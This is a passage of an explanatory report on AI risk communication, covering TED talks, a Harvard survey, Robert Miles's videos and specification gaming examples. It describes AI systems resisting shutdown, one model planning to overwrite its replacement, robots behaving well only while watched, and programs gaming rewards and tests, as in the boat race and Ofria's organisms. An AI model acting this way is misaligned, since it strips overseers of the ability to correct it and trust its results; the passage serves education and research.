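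Muehlhauser ended his reply by telling gifted mathematicians and computer scientists that MIRI was hiring, and that because so little work had been done, they had a decent chance of producing some of the field's first important results. But he published the reply on his personal website four months after Urban's second post, so many of Urban's readers presumably never saw it.

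## TED talks and public lectures

In 2015, the year of Urban's posts, Bostrom presented his argument at TED, a conference that puts its short talks online for free. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher with a popular podcast, later gave a TED talk on the same danger, followed by Russell, Yudkowsky and Bengio. The five speakers differed most in what they wanted listeners to do.

| Speaker | Length | Views by January 2020 | What the speaker wanted | Research problem named |
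|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | 16:31 | 4.6 million | A solution to the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence | Machines that learn our values, decision theory, logical uncertainty |
| Harris, 2016 | 14:27 | 5.0 million | More people thinking about it, and a Manhattan Project for safe AI | None |
| Russell, 2017 | 17:35 | 1.5 million | Help from economists, sociologists and moral philosophers | Learning preferences from flawed behaviour, weighing one person's against another's |
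| Yudkowsky, 2023 | 10:32 | Not yet given | An enforced international ban on large training runs | None he thought could be solved in time |
| Bengio, 2025 | 14:52 | Not yet given | Serious attention to the warnings, and a safer kind of AI | AI that explains things without pursuing goals |

### Bostrom, Harris and Russell

In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. Only about 250,000 generations have passed since the last common ancestor of humans and bonobos, too few for evolution to build complicated new machinery. He argued that fairly minor changes to the brain must therefore have taken us from using broken branches to building ballistic missiles, and that further changes to whatever does the thinking could matter as much.

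Bostrom then gave physical reasons to expect machines to become much more intelligent than humans. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerves at 100 metres a second at most, but at the speed of light in a computer, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. These figures show that much greater intelligence is physically possible, but not that anyone will soon find a program that achieves it. He said that the brain still had "algorithmic tricks" that nobody could reproduce.

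In his 2015 TED talk, Nick Bostrom argued that we might not be able to switch off a superintelligence. He asked why the Neanderthals hadn't switched us off when they had good reason to, and answered that humans could anticipate threats and plan around them. He also doubted that engineers could contain a superintelligence, since human hackers already talk employees into handing over their passwords. He concluded that it would have to share our values, so that it would be safe even if it escaped.

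Bostrom thought it hopeless to write human values down in code. He wanted a machine to use its intelligence to learn them, and he was fairly optimistic that this could work. The machine's values would have to match ours in new situations as well as familiar ones. He also mentioned decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, and logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident to be in a mathematical claim that hasn't been proved or refuted. A mathematics student could have looked up either topic, though Bostrom mentioned both in a single sentence.

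In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris (2016) argued that superintelligence will arrive if three assumptions hold: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, we will keep improving our machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

Harris's assumptions lead to superintelligence but not to disaster. To argue that disaster could follow, he compared how a machine might treat us with how we treat ants, which we don't hate but destroy without a thought when they live where we want to build. The comparison works only if the machine cares as little about us as we do about ants, which alignment research aims to prevent. He also argued that any rate of progress would eventually produce superintelligence. The rate does affect whether researchers finish the safety work first, but Harris said nobody knows how long that work will take,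 so an estimate of 50 years shouldn't comfort anyone.

His most memorable figure has the weakest support. He estimated that a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, because electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones. The arithmetic is right, but Muehlhauser's objection to Urban applies here too, since many questions can't be answered without waiting for an experiment.

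Harris told the audience that he had no solution. He worried that people enjoy the subject. He argued that nobody would call a talk predicting famine for their grandchildren interesting, but people find "death by science fiction" fun. This is a good warning for anyone who explains AI risk with a story, and it applies to both *Universal Paperclips* and Turry.

In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) presented a research programme. He described the coffee robot and the three principles that later went into *Human Compatible*, then spent much of the talk on unsolved problems. He gave the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who made at least one losing move against a computer but didn't want to lose. A machine that learns what people want by watching them therefore needs a model of how they fall short of their own aims, which Russell said would be very complicated.

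Russell used jokes to introduce the problem of serving many people at once. In one, a digital assistant saves its owner's anniversary dinner by delaying the secretary-general's plane. In another, a household robot refuses to cook for its hungry owner and leaves, because people in South Sudan need help more urgently. A third robot has hungry children to feed and an empty fridge, so it cooks the cat. Russell thought that one headline about such an incident would end the domestic robot industry, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem early.

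Russell told the audience they would be provably better off with a robot built on his principles. The proof depends on people making good decisions about the off switch, a condition that came up only in the questions at the end. The host asked why a robot shouldn't just obey anyone who tries to switch it off. Russell called this a terrible idea, because a small child could then switch off a self-driving car.

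Russell has made the same case in other lectures, including the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. In the slides for one public lecture, he wrote of machines with a fixed objective, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" If a machine is instead uncertain what people want and tries to find out, he argued, a better AI leads to a better outcome.

Harris's TED talk, which offered no research problem, had more views than Bostrom's or Russell's, and Russell's had the fewest. On a site that copied TED's data until January 2020, Russell's talk had less than a third as many views as Harris's. Harris's talk had been online about a year longer, but that probably explains only part of the gap. TED's own site has shown a higher count for Harris's talk, 6.2 million.

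### Yudkowsky and Bengio

Yudkowsky's *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* is the shortest of the five. TED lists it at ten and a half minutes, but he speaks for only about six and answers the host's questions for the rest. He had received his invitation a few days earlier and had no slides. He told the audience that he had worked on alignment since 2001 so that everyone wouldn't have to rush later, and that he thought he had failed.

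He described a technical problem with how developers train models, which is by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems approve of. He expected the results to stop being reliable once a model was much cleverer than its trainers. He believed that researchers could solve alignment with unlimited time and attempts, but that they won't get them because the first serious failure will kill everyone. So he called for an international ban on large training runs, in which governments would track AI chip sales and be willing to risk war to destroy an unmonitored data centre. He didn't expect any of this to happen.

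The host asked how an AI would do it. Yudkowsky replied that if someone sent the design of an air conditioner to the 11th century, the people who built it would be surprised when cold air came out, because they wouldn't know the law of nature it uses. This is a fair account of why he couldn't give details, but it gives a sceptic nothing specific to check and a technically minded listener little reason to think their own work could help.

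In *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) relied much more on experiments. He described a study in which an AI read that a new version would replace it and, in its written reasoning, planned to overwrite that version with its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned). He also cited a measurement that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. METR, a non-profit that tracks this, has since found faster growth.

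Bengio was most frightened by agency, the ability to plan and act towards goals. In another talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposed building "Scientist AIs" that try to understand the world but have no goals in it. Developers could use them to monitor and restrain systems that do act. This is a definite research direction, and machine-learning students already have some of the skills for it. It also avoids the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal, if a system can become very good at understanding without acquiring goals.

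### Speakers who built the technology

When Bostrom gave his talk, most AI experts disagreed with him. According to the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Listeners had to judge his argument on its merits, and could reasonably wonder why the experts didn't accept it.

Bengio helped to develop deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Geoffrey Hinton, another of its pioneers, has been giving public lectures about the dangers since 2023. Their warnings are a different kind of evidence, because their judgement carries some weight even with listeners who can't follow the technical details. They know how the systems work and how little anyone understands about what goes on inside them. They are also warning against their own life's work, which people seldom do without a reason. Bengio's warning is more informative because he changed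 his mind. He told the audience that he used to share their doubts, and in 2015 he was one of the sceptics Brundage listed.

Building a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, and Bengio and Hinton don't speak for the whole field. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI would cause human extinction or some similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority who were much more worried. Both figures are alarming for any technology, but a listener who assumed Bengio and Hinton's views were widely shared would overestimate how worried the typical researcher was.

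A speaker's authority probably helps most with people who would otherwise dismiss the subject as science fiction, and a computer science student is more likely to have a supervisor who respects Bengio than one who respects Bostrom. No published experiment seems to have compared speakers like Bengio with speakers like Bostrom. Bengio was not sure that his standing had done much good. He pointed out that no computer scientist is cited more often, so "you'd think that people would heed my warnings", but he usually sensed that people took them as one more apocalyptic prediction.

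### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

The best evidence on how a talk affects its audience comes from Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people value, because they learn from human writing.

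Before and after the event, the audience answered the same anonymous questions on their phones. The main question was how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, 129 filled in the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

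The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Using the midpoint of each range, the median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean is the better guide to the size of the effect because, with only seven ranges to choose from, a few people moving from one range to the next can shift the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

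Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tend to change upward than if both directions are equally likely. The calculation treats the 35 people who changed as coin tosses and compares a fair coin with one that lands on "up" 29 times in 35. The second coin is chosen to match the data exactly, so 3,734 is the highest ratio that these 35 changes could produce. A fair coin is still very unlikely to give this result, so chance is a poor explanation. The ratio doesn't show whether the audience was unusual or felt pressure to agree.

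The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The drop among the experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The other rows are consistent with the talk working by telling people things they didn't know. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

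Kestin and Soares surveyed people about their earlier exposure only after the event, when an hour of argument may have changed how they saw what they had known before. Someone who had just changed their mind might well decide that they hadn't known much, which would produce some of the same pattern even if exposure made no difference.

The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was ten times that of AI researchers surveyed in 2023, although the questions differed slightly and AI had advanced considerably in between. 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreement rose only to 96% because few people were left to persuade. Newcomers started with estimates similar to everyone else's, which suggests that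 people who choose to attend an event about a book with that title are already receptive. The same talk might change more minds in a sceptical audience, or it might annoy them.

Participants were surveyed again within the hour, when little else could have changed their minds, so the event very probably caused the shift. Surveys that ask people to remember what influenced them years ago give weaker evidence of cause. However, the design can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of sitting among people who agreed with him. Some participants may have given the answer they thought he wanted, though anonymity should have limited this. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if the unimpressed left early, the matched group makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Soares is also one of the paper's two authors, although the paper gives enough detail for readers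 to check most of the calculations.

Kestin and Soares did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted a month. They measured concern but did not ask about careers. Of the 89 participants, only 13 were students and another 13 were retired. A further 23 worked in science outside universities and might in principle have moved into alignment. A second questionnaire a year later, asking what people had since read, applied for or changed, would be far more useful for judging whether talks recruit researchers.

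### TED as a first exposure

In the 2024 EA Survey, 3.3% of highly engaged respondents had first heard of effective altruism through a TED talk, compared with 1.8% of the less engaged. So few respondents found effective altruism this way, but those who did were more likely than others to be highly engaged. 80,000 Hours and Astral Codex Ten were more common first sources among the less engaged.

One explanation is that a good talk attracts people who are ready to act. Another is that people who watched a TED talk ten years ago have had longer to become involved, and those who lost interest have stopped filling in the survey. The figures also cover talks on any subject connected with the movement, including Peter Singer's on giving to charity, so the share who arrived through a talk about AI is smaller still.

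## Robert Miles's videos, from Computerphile to his own channel

Robert Miles has been making videos about AI safety for more than ten years. That has let him spend 20 minutes on just an AI's off switch, read the comments, and make another video, whereas a TED speaker has about 15 minutes to explain the danger and rarely gets a second chance.

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. As an undergraduate he decided that human-level AI was possible, would probably arrive in his lifetime, and would not go well by default. He told Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* that he began a PhD because he assumed that solving the problem was a job for a researcher. According to Pour (2024), in *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, Yudkowsky's writing first convinced him to take the subject seriously.

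Miles's PhD was in AI but had nothing to do with neural networks, and academic computer scientists were barely discussing the dangers of AI at the time. While still a student, he began appearing on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and he never finished the degree. According to Shapira's introduction, Miles dropped out in 2011 to concentrate on explaining AI safety. But Miles says the idea of doing this for a living came to him very gradually, after his Computerphile videos had done well.

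### The stamp collector

In *Deadly Truth of General AI?*, an eight-minute Computerphile video from June 2015, Miles described a machine that a stamp collector builds to get him more stamps. The idea goes back to a short article by the computer scientist Nick Hay, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* reprints in part. Hay's device works in four steps:

1. It runs for one year, connected to the internet, where it can send and receive packets (small blocks of data).
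2. It contains a model of the world that predicts what would happen if it sent any given packets.
3. For every possible sequence of packets, it works out how the year would end and counts the stamps.
4. It sends the sequence that ends with the most stamps.

Suppose the model predicts that bidding on eBay would bring in 500 stamps, that emailing other collectors with a clever story would bring in 170,000, and that infecting millions of computers and using them to take over printing works would bring in ten billion. The device sends the virus without weighing the harm against the stamps, because none of the four steps takes harm into account. The model includes the computers' owners only as things that affect the number of stamps. People, like paper, are mostly carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, so with a good enough model and enough time, the best sequence of actions will eventually include using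 people to make stamps.

Uncertainty makes the device more dangerous. If it ranks plans by the average number of stamps they would yield, a plan with a 1% chance of a billion stamps and a 99% chance of none is worth ten million stamps, so the device chooses it over a guaranteed 170,000. A human collector would happily take the guaranteed stamps.

Nobody could build this machine, because no computer could check every option. A full-sized internet packet holds about 1,500 bytes, and the number of ways to fill just one has more than 3,600 digits. A real system would search only a small fraction of the options and would probably first find the plan of buying stamps on eBay. The thought experiment shows that as the search improves while the goal stays the same, it turns up plans that score higher, and past some point the collector would be horrified by them. Miles took up the difficulty of building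 such a machine a month later in *AI Self Improvement*, which asked what would happen if people couldn't build anything so powerful but could build an AI that was better than they were at designing AI.

Many viewers objected that a machine obsessed with stamps would be stupid. Some wrote that it wouldn't count as intelligent unless it had complex goals or could choose its own. Miles answered them with the orthogonality thesis in a later video on his own channel. He argued that an action can be stupid if it fails to serve the goal behind it, but a final goal doesn't serve any further goal, so it can't be stupid in that way.

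Miles also had a good example of why a stamp-collecting machine wouldn't choose a better goal if it could, which Panasenco retells in *Paperclip Maximizer vs Stamp Collector*. The example is a pill that would make murdering your children the only thing that makes you happy, and would then make you endlessly happy once you had done it. Almost nobody would take it, because people judge the offer by what they care about now. The stamp collector would judge an offer to change its goal in the same way.

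In a thread about Western assumptions in AI, Dalcol (2021) called thought experiments designed to create fear of AI "bizarre", even when they are meant to make people act responsibly, and suggested that some of these beliefs could be self-fulfilling. Her worry has some basis, since developers train language models on internet text that includes stories like the stamp collector, though nobody has shown that this one has done any harm. Her objection concerns the story's effects on people and machines, and does not dispute its four steps.

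### The stop button

Miles returned to Computerphile in early 2017 with a series on AI safety research. In Miles (2017), *AI "stop button" problem*, a household robot is making a cup of tea when a baby crawls into its path. The robot has a large red stop button, and its owner rushes over to press it.

Suppose a delivered cup of tea is worth 100 to the robot, and the robot thinks it has a 95% chance of succeeding if nobody interferes. Carrying on then has an expected value of 95. The robot's behaviour depends on how much value its designers have assigned to being switched off.

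| Value of being switched off | Value of carrying on | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | Fends off its owner and steps on the baby |
| 94 | 95 | The same |
| 100 | 95 | Ignores the tea and presses its own button |

The designers could set the value of a button press at exactly 95 to match the value of carrying on, but no fixed value works, because the value of carrying on keeps changing. If the robot finds that the milk has gone off and its chance of success falls to 60%, carrying on is worth only 60, and it presses the button. If it finds fresh milk and its chance rises to 99%, it will fight to stop anyone pressing the button.

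The obvious repairs fail as well, as Summify's summary of the video, *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, explains. If the designers put the button out of the robot's reach, the robot can affect whether it is pressed only through its owner. It will frighten or trick the owner into pressing the button if it wants to be switched off, and if it wants to stay on, it will be gentle around the baby as long as the owner is watching. Miles compared this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an emissions test and ran more cleanly until it was over. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the same idea, but the Volkswagen example makes it much easier to believe, because engineers had already built a machine that behaved well only during the test.

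Keeping the button secret doesn't help for long, because a general intelligence that understands people will guess that they would want one, and it then has a reason to hide that it knows.

In the Boing Boing forum thread *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, one disappointed viewer complained that designers would never do things so crudely and that "simple exceptions" would deal with every case. Someone replied that tea was obviously standing in for a more complicated and useful goal, and that the robot still crushes the baby if being switched off is worth even slightly less than that goal. Miles also argued that an exception for babies doesn't cover the cat, so the designers would have to think of every case beforehand, and that each exception makes the system harder to prove safe.

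The argument assumes a robot that knows what its button does and tries to maximize its score. Holtman (2019) pointed out that it is often easy to make a limited machine correctable. Engineers can fit a self-driving car with an emergency switch and make sure that nothing the car controls can damage the switch or keep people away from it. This is harder with systems general enough to get around such safeguards, including by influencing the people who hold the switch.

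### What research on corrigibility adds

The robot in the video lacks corrigibility, a word Miles himself had suggested. In May 2014 he proposed "corrigible reasoning" in an online discussion about what to call the property, and a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues brought "corrigibility" into the technical literature. Under the paper's criteria, the robot must obey its button and must neither prevent the press nor cause it. Any helper it builds, or new code it writes for itself, must obey the button too. None of the proposals examined in the paper had been shown to meet all of these requirements.

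In one proposal, called utility indifference, the designers address the failure of fixed values by making the value of being switched off always match the value of carrying on. When the robot has a 95% chance of delivering the tea, a press of the button is worth 95 to it, and when the milk goes off, a press is worth 60. The robot always expects the same value whether or not someone presses the button, so it gains nothing by fighting its owner or provoking them into pressing it.

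Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the robot should want to keep the button working, which indifference alone gives it no reason to do. If the cable to the button lies across the shortest route to the kettle, the robot can save a few seconds by cutting it, and it loses nothing because it doesn't care whether anyone can press the button. The robot may therefore disable its off switch without being hostile to it.

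Another approach changes which situation the robot plans for. *Stop button*, a post that takes the problem's name from the video, describes two versions of the owner, one who wants to press the button and one who doesn't. The robot should be switched off in the first case and deliver the tea in the second. It gains nothing by keeping its owner away from the button, because it judges its success at making tea by what would happen if the owner didn't want to press it. It also gains nothing by pressing the button itself, since it would then be off even when its owner wanted tea. The robot needs an accurate idea of what would have happened if its owner had wanted something else, which is hard to build into a trained system.

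*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends the robot that wants to be switched off, which Miles had treated as a failure. Designers could make shutdown the robot's final goal and arrange for it to reach that goal by doing useful work. If it escaped their control, it would have a reason to switch itself off, whereas the stamp collector would have a reason to take over the world. The 2015 paper had raised the main danger, that the machine might find it quicker to manipulate people into shutting it down, for instance by threatening them. Goldstein argues that designers can overcome this, but building a machine that will do harm in order to be stopped is still worrying.

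Corrigibility lets people fix a mistake in a machine's goal after they discover it. Holtman warned that even a perfect stop button would not be enough, because people might not survive the mistake long enough to fix it. He therefore wanted designers to make the original goal as safe as they could and to treat corrigibility as one layer of protection among several.

In August 2017 Miles followed up his stop button video with *Stop Button Solution?*, which explains cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this approach, a robot and a person share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues uses the same idea. Within six months, the two videos had covered a problem, several failed fixes and a current line of research.

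### His own channel

Miles started his own channel, *Robert Miles AI Safety*, in 2017. He had mentioned it on Computerphile, and he says it had a thousand subscribers before its videos had a thousand views. When Pour published his interview with Miles in March 2024, the channel had 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video had about 600,000 views.

Miles's own channel still has a smaller audience than Computerphile. In 2025 he reported that people had watched his channel for 46 million minutes in total, and estimated another 97 million minutes for his Computerphile videos on AI. About two-thirds of his total watch time was therefore on Computerphile, where most subscribers, unlike LessWrong readers, had come for subjects other than AI safety.

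One of his early series explained *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a good choice because viewers could go on to read the paper and the work it cites. One of the paper's five problems is avoiding side effects. For example, a robot told to move a box across a room may knock over a vase in its way, because its goal doesn't mention vases. The baby in the tea video is at risk for the same reason.

Later videos covered inner misalignment, which the stamp collector thought experiment leaves out. Hay wrote the goal into the last step of his design, where anyone can read it, but a trained neural network has no such step. With current methods, developers can't write a goal into a network, though a viewer who has seen only the stamp collector video might think the hard part is choosing the right goal to write.

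His subjects have changed with the technology. Within days of GPT-4's release in March 2023, he returned to Computerphile to discuss the danger of an arms race between AI companies. Lethal Intelligence recalled that video two years later in *Curb your AI safety*. In about May 2025, almost ten years after the stamp collector video, he published *AI Safety Career Advice! (And So Can You!)*, which runs nearly 24 minutes and was for viewers who already accepted the argument and wanted to know what to do. He had been giving similar advice in interviews, and *Interview w/ Rob Miles* lists the resources he recommended to newcomers, including the AI Safety Fundamentals course and AI Safety Support.

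By the time he spoke to Shapira, Miles had become "a little bit more political, but small p political". Technical questions still interested him most, but he thought what people did now mattered more, and he was planning videos to answer bad arguments he kept seeing. He considered the technical problem more tractable than MIRI did, but didn't think civilisation was on track to solve it. He also thought some safety-minded people should work inside AI companies. Shapira, another well-known video-maker on the subject, opposed this, arguing that their presence makes reckless companies look responsible.

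### Why the videos suit technical viewers

Miles defines his terms early and uses them strictly. In Byford and Miles (2021), *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, he told Ben Byford that an agent is something that has a goal and chooses its actions to further it. A thermostat barely qualifies. If someone warms the room, it turns on the air conditioning, so in a sense it resists the change. A chess program qualifies more clearly. Much of what viewers need to know about the tea robot follows from this definition, without assuming that the robot is conscious or wants to live.

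Miles treats general AI as a narrow AI whose one subject is the physical world. He sees it as an extension of programs that play chess, then chess and Go, then Atari games as well. When people told him that general intelligence was impossible, he agreed that nothing could succeed in every imaginable environment, including one of pure chaos, but pointed out that a machine only has to work in our universe, which is fairly regular.

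Miles also prefers to make the weakest claim that supports his conclusion. He said that controlling a superintelligence looks very hard, that we can't be confident of managing it, and that it would be better not to have to try, rather than arguing that nobody could ever do it. This is why he talks about alignment and avoids the older phrase "the control problem". A sceptic could refute the claim that control is impossible with one imaginable method, but to refute Miles's claim they would need a method they would stake everything on.

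Miles answers objections as they come up. When Byford said that all this sounded like science fiction, Miles replied that people were mixing up two statements. Most science fiction predictions don't come true, but every important prediction that did come true sounded like science fiction beforehand, so how a claim sounds tells us very little. Programmers will recognise the mistake of confusing "A implies B" with "B implies A".

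Miles told Shapira that he learned this by answering many strangers' questions on Reddit, which showed him where people got bored or lost and which questions to answer in advance. He simplifies a great deal but can't bring himself to say anything false in a video, and he avoids most interviews because he is less coherent without a script and an edit. Urban's posts were at least as entertaining as Miles's videos, but Muehlhauser found a long list of errors in them. A computer science student who catches a mistake about computers may stop trusting the parts they can't check.

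The videos also give technical viewers alignment problems to work on. In a LessWrong discussion of machines with capped scores, one participant brought up Miles's video on why a cap isn't enough, the problem Bostrom illustrated with his ten-paperclip example. Participants considered capping the average score instead, and one wondered whether they had reinvented a known method.

### AISafety.info

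In a video, Miles could answer only the objections he expected, so he started a question-and-answer site with a team of volunteers. It was first called Stampy, after the stamp collector. Some early users thought the cartoonish name would put off serious people, so the team added a plainer version, which became AISafety.info.

The team tried to serve complete beginners, sceptics and people looking for research to join. It ran two paid "distillation fellowships", in which a few editors spent three months improving the answers. According to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the site had 280 answers when it opened for feedback, and hundreds more in draft. The team wanted to delay the full launch until Miles was happy with the quality and could announce it on his channel. About 20,000 people a month were already visiting.

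In their Manifund funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the team admitted that the site might never attract enough users to justify its cost. By 2026 the site also had a chatbot. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the chatbot searches a chosen set of articles and blog posts for passages relevant to the question, has a language model summarise them, and shows the summary with links. The team warns that it will sometimes make things up and tells users to check the sources.

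The site now competes with general chatbots, which anyone can ask the same questions. Its advantage is that people who know the field chose the sources and wrote the standard answers. It is also better suited than a video to helping someone who is already worried find a course or a job, but the team doesn't seem to have published how many visitors went on to either.

### Fifty people in San Francisco

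In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch was comparing the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels. To learn whose audience mattered most, he asked roughly 50 people over three days questions such as which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He reports that all of them named Miles first, and that three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

This is one of the few attempts to ask people directly, but it was very informal. Abramovitch messaged four people who worked in AI safety and asked the rest in person, at a shared workspace in San Francisco called Mox and at a social event. He accepted that this favoured people close to the field. He didn't say how many of the 50 worked in AI safety, so the three could be most of those who did or a small minority. In his original post, he wrote more cautiously that a few people had careers in the field "at least partially" because of the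 videos.

Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos and podcasts on the same subject, argued that people name Miles first because he was the earliest. For about eight years, Trazzi said, Miles was practically the only person anyone would have called an AI safety YouTuber, and he is easier to remember than a team of animators because he appears on camera. Abramovitch replied that people had also named others, with the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* and the channel *AI in Context* next after Miles.

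Trazzi's objection is a good reason not to use the answers to rank channels by quality. It does much less to weaken the three people's accounts of their own careers, because a video can change someone's plans even if it has no rivals. Being early may even have made Miles's effect larger, because a student in 2017 who preferred videos to books had few alternatives, while a student today who misses Miles will probably find another channel. But the student in 2017 could also have picked up *Superintelligence*, read Urban's posts or listened to a friend.

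Other evidence supports this but doesn't quantify it. Pour credits Miles with educating thousands of people, "including many now working on advocacy, policy, and technical research", but doesn't say how he knows. When organisers in Cambridge started a series of meetings on AI safety, they chose Miles for the opening talk. The notice, University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI*, introduced him as known from Computerphile and his own channel, so they evidently expected local engineers to recognise him. The Filan and AI Safety Support surveys also suggest that his videos are popular with people trying to enter the field.

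Surveys of researchers lack a comparison between people who watched a video and similar people who didn't. Computerphile's audience would have suited that comparison. Its subscribers were mostly people who liked computer science, and the stamp collector video appeared among videos on unrelated subjects, so they must often have watched or missed it by chance.

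## Clips of AI systems gaming their objectives

Nobody could build Miles's stamp collector, so an engineer could fairly treat it as a story. In December 2016, eighteen months after Miles's video, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short post with a clip of a real program that had a similar fault. The program played a boat-racing game, and it is probably still the best-known example of specification gaming, or scoring well while failing the intended task.

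### The boat race

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's team assumed that the score would still reflect how well someone raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. They then trained a program on it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour the ones that earn more points.

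The program learned to steer its boat into an isolated lagoon and turn in a wide circle, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The program could earn more points by staying in the lagoon than by finishing the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each, so a perfect race earns 400. A boat circling three targets earns 30 points a lap, so after 14 laps it has 420 and can keep going.

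The targets are an example of reward shaping, in which designers reward a program for intermediate steps because it might never reach the end by trial and error. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) notes that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". This means that designers give every position a value, such as the distance covered so far, and reward the program only for changes in that value. A boat that earned 50 points for moving 50 metres forward would then lose them on the way back, so a full circle would earn nothing. CoastRunners gave points for every hit and never deducted any for turning round. The game's makers didn't need to worry about this because their players wanted to win the race.

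Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. A program could learn by copying human players, nearly all of whom would head for the finish. People could also watch it play and rate its performance, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Finally, the program could train on many racing games and infer that the goal is usually to finish. They noted that this third remedy could go wrong if the earlier games had only a small penalty for leaving the road, because the program might then treat leaving the road as a minor problem even when the stakes were high.

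Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on screen. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball. Krakovna and colleagues use this clip to show that a reward learned from human feedback can have loopholes too.

Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) analyses the boat for readers of a textbook on value alignment. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms and failures involving AI, lists the incident's timing as "post-deployment", although it happened in an internal OpenAI experiment. Newcomers who find the boat there may think the incident was more serious than it was.

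### Two collections

Researchers who evolve computer programs had been telling such stories for decades. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs with random changes, and the programs that do best on an automatic score, the fitness function, leave the most offspring. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked people in the field for their anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

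In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The result was tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. Another team evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In a related experiment, one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, which caused the test to give a perfect score to it and all competing programs.

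The anecdote closest to alignment concerns comes from Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them.

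Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched those of the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to sometimes perform and sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of getting through the test, and could copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by comparing each organism's copying speed with its ancestors' while it was running.

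These organisms had no plan and didn't know anyone was testing them. Ofria removed every mutant whose speed showed up in the test, which left the ones whose speed didn't. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a machine intelligent enough to recognize a test, but selection can produce a crude version of the same result without intelligence if the people running the test also use it to decide what survives.

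Lehman and colleagues mainly wanted to show biologists that evolution can be creative outside living things. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, had alignment in mind when she published *Specification gaming examples in AI* in April 2018. She merged several existing lists, including one by Gwern Branwen, into a public spreadsheet with a form for submitting more examples. It had 30 entries at first and about 60 by 2020.

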